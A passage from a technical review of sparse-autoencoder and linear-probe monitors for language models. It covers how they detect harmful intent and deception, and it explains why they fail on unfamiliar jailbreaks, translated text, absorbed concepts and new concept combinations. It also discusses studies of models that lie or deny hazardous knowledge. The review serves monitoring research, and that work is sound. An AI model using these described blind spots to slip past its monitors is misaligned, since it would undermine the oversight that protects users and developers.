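The 50-signal example can also show when a narrower probe is better. Suppose 10 of the signals are spurious and reverse on unfamiliar prompts, where each is 0.4 lower in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, while the other 40 work as before.

| Signals used | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| All 40 reliable signals | 0.96 | 0.96 |
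| 20 reliable signals | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 reliable signals | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 4 reliable signals and 1 spurious one | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Removing only the spurious signals helps a lot on unfamiliar prompts. But a probe on five reliable signals does worse than the full probe, even though a fifth of the full probe's signals have reversed, and matching the full probe takes 18 reliable signals. A sparse probe can therefore avoid every spurious signal and still generalise worse, because it leaves out too much of the true signal.

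In the deception experiment by Yoo and Skapars, the full probe transferred poorly, so there was more to gain from using fewer directions. The probe relied mainly on principal components with high variance. Of the 15 components with the largest weights, 13 were among the 22 with the highest variance. The components that transferred best mostly had lower variance. When Yoo and Skapars searched for the best components for each of the three test scenarios, only 5 of the 35 picks were among those 22.

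The search picked no component for all three scenarios and only five for two. This fits the idea that different kinds of deception need different directions, although a search with limited data would also pick somewhat different components each time. The descriptions identified only some of the shared components. The language model gave its highest rating to a shared component that contrasted denial with giving details, but a low rating to another that contrasted medical leave with project updates.

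Yoo and Skapars also compared the components with the dictionary of an SAE for the same model. Components with lower variance tended to match the dictionary directions less closely, with a rank correlation of −0.86 between a component's position in the list and the quality of its best match. Many of the components that transferred were far down the list, so an SAE probe might need many latents to reproduce them. This is a guess, because Yoo and Skapars did not train SAE probes.

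Researchers can also choose directions without using examples from the test scenarios. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had models play deceptive and honest characters and used the main differences between the resulting activations as directions. On Llama 3.2 3B, limiting probes to the first of these directions helped most where transfer between datasets had been weak, but it worsened transfer in a few cases where it had been strong. Restricting a probe that already generalises well, like the linear probe for harmful intent, would probably help little and could discard useful signal.

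*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) extended the method with characters who deny knowing things they know. It used one direction, the average activation for deceptive characters minus the average for honest ones. At the middle layer, this direction ranked lies better than probes trained on single datasets for three of the four models in Liars' Bench, but it failed on Qwen. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on several datasets did equally well when the researchers excluded the hardest dataset, in which the model denies having hazardous knowledge.

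On that dataset, the direction mostly tracked the wording of the reply. Al Zami and colleagues checked this by comparing 78 lies with 112 honest answers, all with the same wording, "I do not know the answer." At Llama's middle layer, no persona direction did better on this comparison than random directions could.

They then built another direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, using the same denial as the reply to both. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. Detecting this kind of lie requires information about both the model's knowledge and its reply, and a probe limited to one direction can easily capture only the wording.

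## What happens when the inputs change

An SAE probe depends on two sets of training data. Researchers train the SAE, usually on a vast amount of general text, and fit the classifier on labelled examples, usually a few thousand at most. The text the probe is used on can differ from both. If it differs from the SAE's training text, the dictionary may lack the latents needed to classify it. If it differs from the labelled examples, the chosen latents may stop tracking the concept, even when the dictionary contains better ones.

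### SAEs that had seen too little chat

Google DeepMind trained its original SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 on the chat model's activations, but the text was pretraining data formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. After disappointing first results in detecting harmful intent, Smith and colleagues suspected that these SAEs had never learned the concepts that matter in a conversation. They trained some SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned others on it, and the two methods gave similar results. Fine-tuning was quicker and closed about half the gap between the original SAEs and the linear probe.

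The team tried several ways to close the remaining gap. They fine-tuned SAEs first trained on the base model as well as SAEs trained on the chat model. They started fine-tuning before the original training had finished, so that the total number of steps stayed the same. They also reset some latents to random values first, in case the existing ones were all in use and couldn't adapt, and added prompts from the probes' training set to the fine-tuning data. None of these changes made a clear difference to the probes.

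Adding the probe prompts didn't help, which is weak evidence that unfamiliar text wasn't the SAEs' only remaining problem, though the added prompts presumably didn't include the unfamiliar jailbreaks.

In an earlier study, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) showed more directly how the choice of training text affects an SAE. They trained two SAEs on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using the same settings, with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens each. One learned from the Pile, a collection of general text, and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each explained more variance on the kind of text it was trained on.

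| SAE trained on | Explained variance, chat | Explained variance, general text |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| General text | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The chat SAE captured the refusal direction with far fewer latents than the general-text SAE, even though a six-point difference on chat looks tolerable. The refusal direction is the model's mean activation on harmful instructions minus its mean activation on harmless ones, and earlier work had found that removing it makes a model stop refusing. The researchers ranked each SAE's latents by how much their mean values differed between 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, then approximated the refusal direction with the dictionary directions of the top $k$ latents. It took more than 32 latents from the general-text SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

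The two SAEs' latents also activated in different contexts. The chat SAE's top latent was active on the formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal. The general-text SAE's top latent was active on similar tokens, but often at the end of the assistant's reply. Its latent closest to the refusal direction responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", wherever they occurred. A probe on that latent would do badly on the harmful-intent study's innocuous requests, which contain dangerous-sounding text.

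Kissane and colleagues guess that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile to get one of the SAE's 32,768 latents, while text that merely mentions harm is more common. This is consistent with the training loss, which disadvantages rare concepts. The training text mattered more than which model the activations came from. An SAE trained on the base model's activations from chat text captured the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations from the Pile.

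The study covers one very small model, one SAE per dataset and only the original ReLU design. It also tests whether a suitable latent exists, which is easier than showing that a probe on that latent works on new jailbreaks. Half of the gap remained after chat fine-tuning, which suggests that a suitable latent can exist even when a probe on it doesn't work on new jailbreaks.

### SAEs for a single domain

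If training an SAE on more chat data helps with chat, one could go further and train an SAE only on the domain of interest. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) did this with medicine in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They point out that even very large general SAEs have gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in an SAE with 34 million latents. Training on a narrower range of text leaves more latents for each subject.

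JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at every level of sparsity. A linear map could also predict less of their remaining error, so they had left out fewer whole subspaces. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and for the sense of taste. The researchers' examples from a Gemma Scope SAE include latents for the word "often" and for forms of the verb "get".

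These results are about reconstruction and descriptions, and O'Neill and colleagues say the benefits for downstream use still need testing. The training text also seems narrower than "medicine" suggests. About 183,000 of the 195,000 examples come from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, so the SAEs may have specialised in exam questions as much as in medicine. If a hospital applied them to doctors' notes, the inputs would again differ from the training text.

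Training an SAE on very narrow data could also split a single idea across many latents. In the LessWrong discussion of *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a reader asked what would happen if an SAE were trained only on refusals. One of the researchers guessed that it would split ideas this way, using its spare latents for niche combinations of concepts.

### A living room in French

The right SAE does not protect a probe whose labelled examples are unlike the texts it meets later. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with eight of their tasks on Gemma 2 9B. They trained each probe on the ordinary dataset and tested it on 300 altered examples:

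- For three tasks about phrases, such as whether a sentence contains "living room" or "social security", they changed the language.
- For three tasks about historical figures, they altered how the names were written or substituted cartoon characters.
- For grammaticality and logical entailment, they used existing "extreme" versions of the test data.

As in the label-noise test, the researchers compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe, built from an SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 114. Logistic regression generally did better. The test covered only eight tasks with a mix of alterations, so it provides little evidence about which kinds of change hurt SAE probes most.

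The clearest example of what went wrong is the latent for living rooms, whose AUROC fell from at least 0.99 on English sentences to 0.64 on French ones. The researchers had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and measured the latent's activation on each translation. It was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Removing spurious latents from the probe could not have fixed this, because this latent was about living rooms and still failed.

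A simple formula shows how much silence an AUROC of 0.64 implies. Suppose a latent is never active on negative examples and is silent on a share $s$ of the positive ones. Each active positive example ranks above every negative one, and each silent one ties with them all, which counts as half. So

$$\text{AUROC} = (1 - s) + \tfrac{1}{2}s = 1 - \tfrac{s}{2}.$$

An AUROC of 0.64 corresponds to the latent not activating on 72% of the positive sentences. The latent was presumably still active on some French sentences for other reasons, or slightly more active on positive examples than on negative ones.

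The English results showed no sign of this problem, since the description was accurate for English and the latent separated the English sentences almost perfectly. The SAE may or may not have had a separate latent for French living rooms. The label "living rooms" suggests a meaning independent of language, but the latent represented something closer to an English phrase.

### Absorption

A latent can also fail on inputs in the same language and format as those it works on. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using spelling, because the right answer is always clear. They looked for latents that responded to words with a given first letter and compared them with linear probes, and no Gemma Scope SAE matched the probes.

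In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It activated on most such words but not on "short", even though the model could spell "short" and a linear probe on the same activation classified it correctly. A different latent, which responded to variants of the word "short", activated instead.

The researchers traced the missing information to this second latent. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on the word "short" it was about five times as active as the main latent usually was, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Setting it to zero hurt the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from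 the latent's direction before setting it to zero, which showed that the specific latent had absorbed the general concept.

The training loss explains why. Let $g_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $g_2$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. An ordinary S-word has the activation $g_1$, and "short" has $g_1 + g_2$, because it always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues consider an SAE with the two encoder directions

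$$g_1 - \delta g_2 \quad\text{and}\quad g_2$$

and the two dictionary directions

$$g_1 \quad\text{and}\quad g_2 + \delta g_1,$$

where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On an ordinary S-word, the latents are $(1, 0)$ whatever the value of $\delta$. On "short", they are $(1 - \delta,\, 1)$, and the reconstruction is

$$(1 - \delta)\,g_1 + (g_2 + \delta g_1) = g_1 + g_2 .$$

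The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the sum of the latent values on "short" is $2 - \delta$, so full absorption halves the sparsity penalty on that word. The proof lets the second dictionary direction grow longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, as is usual, the "short" latent has to rise to $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty falls only from 2 to about 1.41. If the penalty instead counts active latents, it falls from 2 to 1.

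Small experiments matched the proof's prediction. The researchers trained an SAE with four latents on four synthetic concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one concept occurred only together with a more common one, the SAE's latent for the common concept switched off whenever the rarer one was present. When the common concept's strength varied a little, absorption became partial, and the latent fell from 1 to 0.22 when the rarer concept was present, or to 0 if the common concept was also somewhat weaker than usual. When the rarer concept appeared without the common one in 5% of its occurrences, the common concept's latent still fell to 0.67.

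Suppose that, instead of spelling latents, an SAE has one latent for requests for dangerous help and another for requests about ricin, and that the ricin latent has absorbed the general one. If 1% of the harmful prompts in the training and test data are about ricin, a probe on the general latent has an AUROC of 0.995, by the formula above. If 30% of the harmful prompts in deployment are about ricin or some other absorbed topic, the AUROC falls to 0.85. A linear probe along $g_1$ gives all of these prompts the same score, because the activation still contains $g_1$ in full.

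Adding the ricin latent to the SAE probe would let it classify the ricin prompts correctly. But the selection methods can find that latent only if the labelled examples contain enough ricin prompts, and every other absorbed topic needs its own latent. Chanin and colleagues warn that a high-stakes classifier may need many more latents than one would expect from looking at the main one.

Absorption cannot fully explain the harmful-intent results. It leaves the reconstruction intact, so it should not hurt a linear probe on the reconstruction, but Smith and colleagues' probes on reconstructions lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts.

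The spelling study found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a few that the researchers trained on Qwen and Llama models. Their measure probably understates it, because it counts a case only if all the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes their place. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, but no width or sparsity eliminated it. Letter latents in very sparse SAEs tended to be right when active but miss many words, while those in less sparse SAEs missed fewer words but activated on more wrong ones. This may partly explain why the least sparse SAEs, those with the highest L0, made the best probes in the 113-dataset benchmark.

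### Splitting, hedging and missed activations

In feature splitting, a concept that has one latent in a small SAE has several in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. To detect such splits, they trained probes on increasing numbers of latents and looked for F1 to rise by more than 0.03. Adding a second latent clearly raised F1 for the letter L but changed it little for N.

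They don't consider this kind of splitting a problem for interpretation, since both latents are easy to find and understand, but it can still make a probe fail. If all the labelled examples are in lowercase, the lowercase latent classifies them perfectly and the capital latent is never active, so no selection method would choose the capital latent. The probe then misses headlines in capitals. A larger $k$ doesn't help, because a latent that is never active in the training data gets no weight.

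Hedging has nearly the opposite effect: the latent responds to too much. It can occur when a dictionary has too few latents for concepts that tend to appear together. Suppose an SAE has only one latent to spare for danger, with direction $g_A$, and role-play, with direction $g_B$. Both directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, both concepts have strength 1, and 40% of dangerous texts also involve role-play. If the latent is active at a constant value on dangerous texts only, the dictionary direction with the lowest squared error is proportional to the average activation on those texts,

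$$g_A + 0.4\,g_B .$$

The latent's direction now has a role-play component. Switching the latent on for a harmless text with role-play would remove about 14% of the squared error, so training also favours switching it on there, unless the sparsity penalty outweighs that reduction.

This latent would look excellent on a labelled dataset in which most role-play is part of a jailbreak, but it would also fire on harmless role-play. Wider SAEs should be less prone to hedging, because they have more latents for each concept, but they are more prone to absorption. The calculation describes an incentive to hedge and doesn't measure how often hedging affects dictionaries with 100,000 latents.

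In the simplest failure, unfamiliar texts can express a single concept too weakly to activate its latent, which stays at zero below a threshold. Suppose the strength of harmful intent averages 1 in familiar harmful prompts, 0.5 in unfamiliar ones and 0 in harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. A linear probe can use the strength itself, while a latent with a threshold of 0.5 outputs zero for any strength below that.

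| Classifier | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Strength itself | above 0.999 | 0.96 |
| Latent with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.75 |

Almost all familiar harmful prompts are above the threshold, so the cut-off hides few of them, but it hides half of the unfamiliar ones. The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles what Smith and colleagues observed with their sparse probes. One of their reasons for expecting less of SAEs is that latents have poor sensitivity, meaning they tend to stay off when they should be on.

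Researchers can easily overlook missed activations because they usually study a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active. Those texts show only whether the latent is right when it is active. For example, when Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script was strongly active, the text was almost always Arabic. To find out how much Arabic text the latent missed, one has to start from a collection of Arabic text and count how often the latent was inactive.

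### Repairs

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known fix for absorption. Their first latents have to reconstruct the activation both alone and with the rest of the dictionary. Suppose the small inner dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. On the word "short", the inner reconstruction has a squared error of 1 if the letter latent is active and 2 if it is inactive. Absorption therefore increases the inner reconstruction loss, which pushes training toward keeping the letter latent active.

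Smith and colleagues thought that Matryoshka SAEs had made substantial progress on absorption, and they called the design an optimistic sign. Whether it improves classifiers is much less certain. Kantamneni and colleagues found at most a slight gain from newer designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, even when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. The small inner dictionary should also make hedging more likely, since it has few latents for many concepts.

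More recent designs have their own versions of the spelling test. *Tree SAE* (2026), which arranges latents in a hierarchy, follows the original procedure closely and counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also measures partial absorption by calculating how much of the letter's direction comes from latents other than the main ones. This paper extends the test from letters to families of concepts, a step towards practical uses. O'Neill and colleagues had objected that a latent's performance on first letters does not predict absorption in a specialised field such as medicine, and the same objection applies to safety.

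### Answerability

Changing the language or the spelling of names leaves the task much the same. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether a question can be answered, a concept that looks quite different from one setting to the next. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents at layers 20 and 31. They trained on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages paired with questions that the passage may or may not answer.

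They searched for the single latents that best predicted answerability and fitted a probe to each. At layer 31, the best latents had an accuracy of about 0.8 on new SQuAD questions, against 0.9 for a linear probe. The researchers then tried both on four other datasets:

- IDK has questions in the style of SQuAD, such as where an arrest took place when the passage doesn't say.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, and its unanswerable ones come from pairing a question with the passage of a similar one.
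- Equation asks for the result of a calculation in which one variable may have no value.
- Celebrity asks for the age of a person who is either a famous actor or an invented name.

The latents transferred unevenly. Several did well on Equation, as did the linear probe, and a few matched the probe on IDK. Some did well on Celebrity, where the probe did badly. The latents did badly on BoolQ. At layer 20, both latents and linear probes generally transferred worse.

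The linear probes were also unstable. When the researchers trained ten of them on different samples of SQuAD, accuracy on the other datasets varied a lot, even though the probes' directions were very similar. Rewording the prompt template in five ways hardly affected either method. Linear probes look less reliable here than in the harmful-intent study, which suggests that their near-perfect result there was partly due to the task.

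Heindrich and colleagues then searched for the best latent on each dataset using that dataset's own labels, and found one with an accuracy above 0.8 every time. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because by the formula for chance correlations, the best of 131,072 irrelevant latents would reach an accuracy of only about 0.54 on 2,000 examples, or 0.59 on the 484 examples in IDK. But at layer 20, the good latents for BoolQ, Equation and Celebrity were not the ones the search on SQuAD had found. The researchers conclude that the standard search can easily fail even when good latents exist.

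It is less clear whether these latents represent answerability. A latent for famous actors would do well on Celebrity, and one for undefined variables would do well on Equation, but neither would indicate whether a passage mentions someone's date of birth. The researchers suspect that the SAE has special latents for knowledge about celebrities. If the model handles each kind of unanswerable question separately, there may be no latent that works on all of them for a search on SQuAD to find. Splitting, which the researchers suggest as one cause, would produce the same result, because the model would have a general concept but the dictionary would contain only its special cases.

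The researchers also built probes on up to five latents, trying many combinations and keeping those that did best on the training data. These probes were more accurate on SQuAD, but on the other datasets they were no better than the best single latent, and sometimes worse. Probes that used more latents also had directions closer to those of the linear probes. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD could make transfer considerably worse for both methods, perhaps because BoolQ's mismatched passages show only one way a question can lack an answer.

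## New combinations of familiar concepts

A prompt can be unfamiliar even if a probe's training data contained every concept in it. For example, the data may include many harmful requests and many film scripts, but no harmful requests written as film scripts. Researchers call this a compositional shift. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) lists as an open question how well sparse coding works on inputs unlike the training data. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues argue that linear probes and SAEs should both fail under compositional shifts, and that an older, slower method of computing sparse codes can succeed.

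### Storing a concept and reading it

Their argument depends on a distinction that Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make precise. A model stores concepts linearly if its activations are sums of concept directions, as SAEs assume. A concept is linearly readable if a linear probe can recover its strength. Suppose a model stores $m$ concepts with strengths $z_i$ and directions $g_i$. (In this section $z$ refers to the concepts, and $h$ to the values of an SAE's latents.) A probe $b_i$ for concept $i$ computes

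$$b_i \cdot x \;=\; z_i\,(b_i \cdot g_i) \;+\; \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot g_j) .$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other concepts. Two concepts in two dimensions need not interfere. If their directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the probe $(1, -0.75)$ recovers the first concept exactly because it is perpendicular to the second direction. But when concepts outnumber dimensions, a probe generally can't be perpendicular to all the other directions.

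How much this matters depends on $k$, the largest number of concepts active at once. If the method of recovery can be nonlinear, classical results from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a number of dimensions proportional to

$$k \ln\frac{m}{k}$$

is enough. One such method considers every combination of directions that adds up to $x$ and picks the one whose strengths have the smallest sum of absolute values. Garg and colleagues prove that if linear probes have to recover all the concepts, the number of dimensions must be at least proportional to

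$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{m}{k} .$$

The square arises because interference can add up. If a probe's error must stay below $\epsilon$ and $k$ other concepts all push it the same way, each overlap $b_i \cdot g_j$ has to be smaller than about $\epsilon/k$. Random directions overlap that little only if the number of dimensions grows roughly with $k^2$. The proof shows that other arrangements can't do much better. With too few dimensions, some probe overlaps by more than $\epsilon/k$ with at least $2k$ other concepts. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, so a text in which $k$ such concepts are fully active pushes the probe off by more than $\epsilon$.

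With a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, and the unknown constants in both laws set to 1, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. The activations of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so by this estimate the model could store a million concepts that a nonlinear method could recover but linear probes could not.

The second figure is only illustrative, because the constants are unknown and the proof does not cover this case. The proof requires the error $\epsilon$ to be larger than $k^{3/2}\sqrt{5/m}$, which is about 2.2 here. The strengths lie between −1 and 1, so even a probe that always outputs zero has an error of at most 1. For an error of 0.5 with 100 active concepts, the proof would apply only if there were at least 20 million concepts.

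Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to yes-or-no concepts and to probes with a bias and an activation function. A standard SAE encoder computes each latent this way, so it has much the same limit as a set of linear probes, even though it is nonlinear.

Nonlinear recovery also has a limit. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that activations with 4,096 dimensions could hold 10 million recoverable concepts only if no more than about 185 are active at once. Above that number, no method can guarantee correct recovery.

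### One pass or many

An SAE's encoder computes all the latents in a single pass. Researchers call this amortised inference, because training pays the cost of solving the problem once and every later input reuses the solution. The alternative is to keep the dictionary $D$ fixed and solve a new problem for each activation:

$$\min_{h}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - D h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1 .$$

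This is nearly the loss used to train a simple SAE, but here the computer adjusts the latent values for one input instead of the weights for all inputs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues solve it with an algorithm called FISTA, which works as follows:

1. Set every latent to zero.
2. Compute the residual $x - Dh$, the part of the activation that the latents do not yet reproduce.
3. Raise each latent in proportion to how well its direction matches the residual, or lower it if the match is negative.
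4. Move every latent towards zero by a fixed amount, and set it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that amount.
5. Go back to the second step, carrying over part of the previous change to speed things up, and repeat 100 to 300 times.

Leaving out the carried-over part, one round with step size $\eta$ is

$$h \leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\!\left(h + \eta\, D^{\top}(x - D h)\right),$$

where $S_{\eta\lambda}$ is the shrinking in the fourth step.

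Suppose the dictionary directions are again $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation is $(1, 0)$, so only the first concept is present. An encoder with the same two directions and no bias outputs 1 and 0.6. The second latent is active only because its direction overlaps with the first. The repeated procedure corrects this false activation with $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Round | First latent | Second latent |
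|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Final value | 0.90 | 0 |

As the first latent grows, it accounts for more of the activation and leaves less for the second latent to match. An encoder that computes every latent at once can't adjust the second latent in response. A trained encoder could avoid the mistake here by using $(0, 1.25)$ for the second latent, which is perpendicular to the first direction. With more concepts than dimensions, an encoder generally can't do this for every latent.

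*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that a simple SAE encoder falls short of the best possible recovery even where sparse coding can solve the problem. Sparse coding is less practical, though, because it takes 100 or more rounds, each requiring about as much computation as a pass through an encoder, or more.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

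The smallest example in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* has three concepts in a two-dimensional activation space, with at most two active at once. In training, the active pair is either $(z_1, z_2)$ or $(z_2, z_3)$, and the pair $(z_1, z_3)$ appears only in the test. Each active concept has a random strength between 0 and 1, and the classifier must decide whether $z_1$ is above ½, which can be thought of as a danger threshold.

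Let the first direction be $(2, 0)$, and let the other two have length 1 and point 120 degrees to either side of it, at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. A linear probe that reads $z_1$ perfectly on the first training pair has to be perpendicular to the second direction. That leaves only one choice, and its score works out as

$$b \cdot x = z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} z_3 .$$

On $(z_1, z_2)$ the score equals $z_1$. On $(z_2, z_3)$ it is zero or negative, which correctly indicates no danger. The probe therefore classifies all the training data correctly, but on $(z_1, z_3)$ the third concept lowers the score. If $z_1 = 0.7$ and $z_3 = 0.8$, the score is 0.3 and the probe misses the danger. It misses half of the dangerous cases in the test and never raises a false alarm, so its accuracy is 75%.

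Sparse coding gets the same case right. The activation is $(1, -0.69)$. Reproducing it with the first two directions would require a negative $z_2$, and the last two can't produce a positive first coordinate with positive strengths. The only pair that works is the first and third directions, with strengths 0.7 and 0.8. This requires knowing the three directions, but not having examples of them together.

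The damage depends on the angles. Write $c$ for the weight that the score gives to $-z_3$, so $c = ½$ here. The test accuracy is $1 - c/2$ if $c$ is at most ½, and $½ + 1/(8c)$ if it is larger. With both angles at 100 degrees, the accuracy is about 91%. With angles of 160 and 110 degrees to the second and third directions, it is only about 59%, where guessing would give 50%. (The paper derives equivalent formulas but seems to have swapped the conditions for using them, since at 100 degrees its version would give an accuracy above 100%.)

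The problem is much less visible in AUROC. With the angles at 120 degrees, the probe misses half the dangerous cases on the new pair but still has an AUROC of 0.96. The third concept lowers the scores of both dangerous and harmless cases, so their ranking stays mostly the same, but the cut-off is now too high.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained SAEs on the three-concept data. A standard SAE did not recover the concepts. An SAE with an extra layer of 256 units in its encoder recovered them almost perfectly on the training pairs but got the new pair completely wrong. It represented every new activation using only the pairs in its training data. To recover the concepts this well on the training pairs, the SAE must have roughly the right dictionary, so the failure in this small case probably comes from the encoder.

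### Larger experiments

The main experiments used the same kind of synthetic data, with 50 to 10,000 concepts and usually 10 active at a time. The label was again whether the first concept's strength was above ½. In the training data, the first concept appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list. When it was absent, the active concepts could come from anywhere in it. In the test data, the first concept was always active, and all the other active concepts came from the second half.

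The researchers measured the accuracy of a logistic regression on the codes, and also how well each method recovered the concepts. For recovery, they matched every code with one concept and averaged the correlations between them, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery. The comparison below changes one of the two parts of an SAE and keeps the other, to separate their effects.

| Dictionary | How the codes are computed | Typical correlation |
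|---|---|---|
| True directions | FISTA | 0.95 or more |
| Learned by sparse coding | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | SAE encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |

With the true dictionary, FISTA was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size, so the task was solvable. Replacing an SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping its dictionary brought no real gain. Starting FISTA from the encoder's output made no difference either. This is expected because the problem has a single best solution and 100 rounds were enough to reach it.

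FISTA's sparsity penalty in these tests was 1,000 times the one used to train the SAEs, so the researchers also tried penalties from 0.001 to 2. With 5,000 concepts, the best setting raised the correlation for some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4, still far below what the true dictionary allowed. The SAEs' dictionary columns pointed in the wrong directions, although their lengths were correct.

Sparse coding can also learn its own dictionary, by alternating between computing codes with FISTA and adjusting the dictionary's directions to fit them. With up to 500 concepts, this method was 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. In another experiment, with 100 concepts in 47 dimensions and at least 1,000 training examples, sparse coding scored 88% and the linear probe 68%. SAE codes did worse than the linear probe in that experiment, regardless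 of the number of examples. More data barely improved the ReLU and TopK SAEs, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse, with its correlation falling from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

Learned sparse coding lost its advantage as the number of concepts grew. With 10,000 concepts, its correlation fell to about 0.3, below that of the linear probe. With 5,000 concepts, neither sparse coding nor the SAEs found the right directions, and the average cosine similarity between the learned directions and the true ones was only 0.2 to 0.35. Even a TopK SAE, which activated the correct number of latents, activated the right ones only 3% of the time with 5,000 concepts.

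These results support only the claim that per-input sparse coding handles new combinations well if it has a good dictionary. They don't yet justify replacing a linear probe with sparse coding, because real models presumably have far more than 500 concepts. The paper's large-scale results don't support the practical advice in its title.

### Which part is to blame

Barin-Pacela and colleagues have given two different answers to this question. In their abstract in the proceedings of UAI, a machine-learning conference held in August 2026, they attribute the failures of SAEs to amortised inference. They write that computing codes afresh for each input greatly improves performance on new combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary. In the revised text of October 2026, they say instead that the dictionary is the limiting factor and that replacing the encoder does not close the gap. In the abstract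 listed by ICML, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* also attributes the failures to the dictionary.

The later text deserves more weight because it includes the experiments that hold the dictionary fixed and a test of whether the sparsity penalty could explain the result, but it is not fully consistent. One appendix describes consistent gains from replacing the encoder, especially on new combinations, while the main text reports no consistent gain in accuracy. The paper also gives two values for the lowest correlation with the true dictionary (0.95 and 0.83) and two for the number of concepts up to which sparse coding leads (500 and 1,000).

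The TopK SAE with 100 concepts doesn't fit the conclusion either. Its dictionary directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA with that dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.87 on new combinations. The SAE's own codes reached only about 0.35 to 0.45 on familiar combinations in the experiment on training-set size, and only about half of the latents it activated were correct. By the paper's own criteria, a good dictionary with poor codes suggests that the encoder is the problem. TopK was also an exception in the synthetic tests of Korznikov and colleagues, where other designs recovered few concepts despite explaining most of the variance.

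The two answers may be less opposed than they seem, because an SAE learns its dictionary through its encoder. If the encoder activates the wrong latents during training, the dictionary adjusts to them, and a better inference method can't undo this afterwards. Learned sparse coding instead computes good codes before each adjustment to the dictionary. In one experiment, starting sparse coding from the TopK SAE's dictionary raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.94 within 5 rounds, while starting from a random dictionary took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. The SAE's dictionary was therefore a useful starting point that could still be improved. With 5,000 concepts or more, starting from the SAE's dictionary no longer led to a good one.

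Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, provide some evidence that the encoder matters. When they reduced or removed SAEs' reliance on a shared encoder, they report much less severe forms of several known faults, including feature absorption, feature splitting, and latents that are never active or active on too many tokens. They also propose a compromise that groups similar latents to limit the computation needed to optimise for each input. They measured the quality of the latents, not accuracy on new combinations of concepts.

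Missing combinations can also make the right dictionary harder to identify. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that if the data contain every combination of concepts, any efficient alternative to the true dictionary that reproduces the data perfectly must use at least twice as many concepts on some inputs. Ordinary text does not contain every combination, so the guarantee may not hold for SAEs trained on it. However, missing combinations can't be the main reason the SAEs failed in the small synthetic experiments, because sparse coding learned good dictionaries from the same data.

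### A test on real activations

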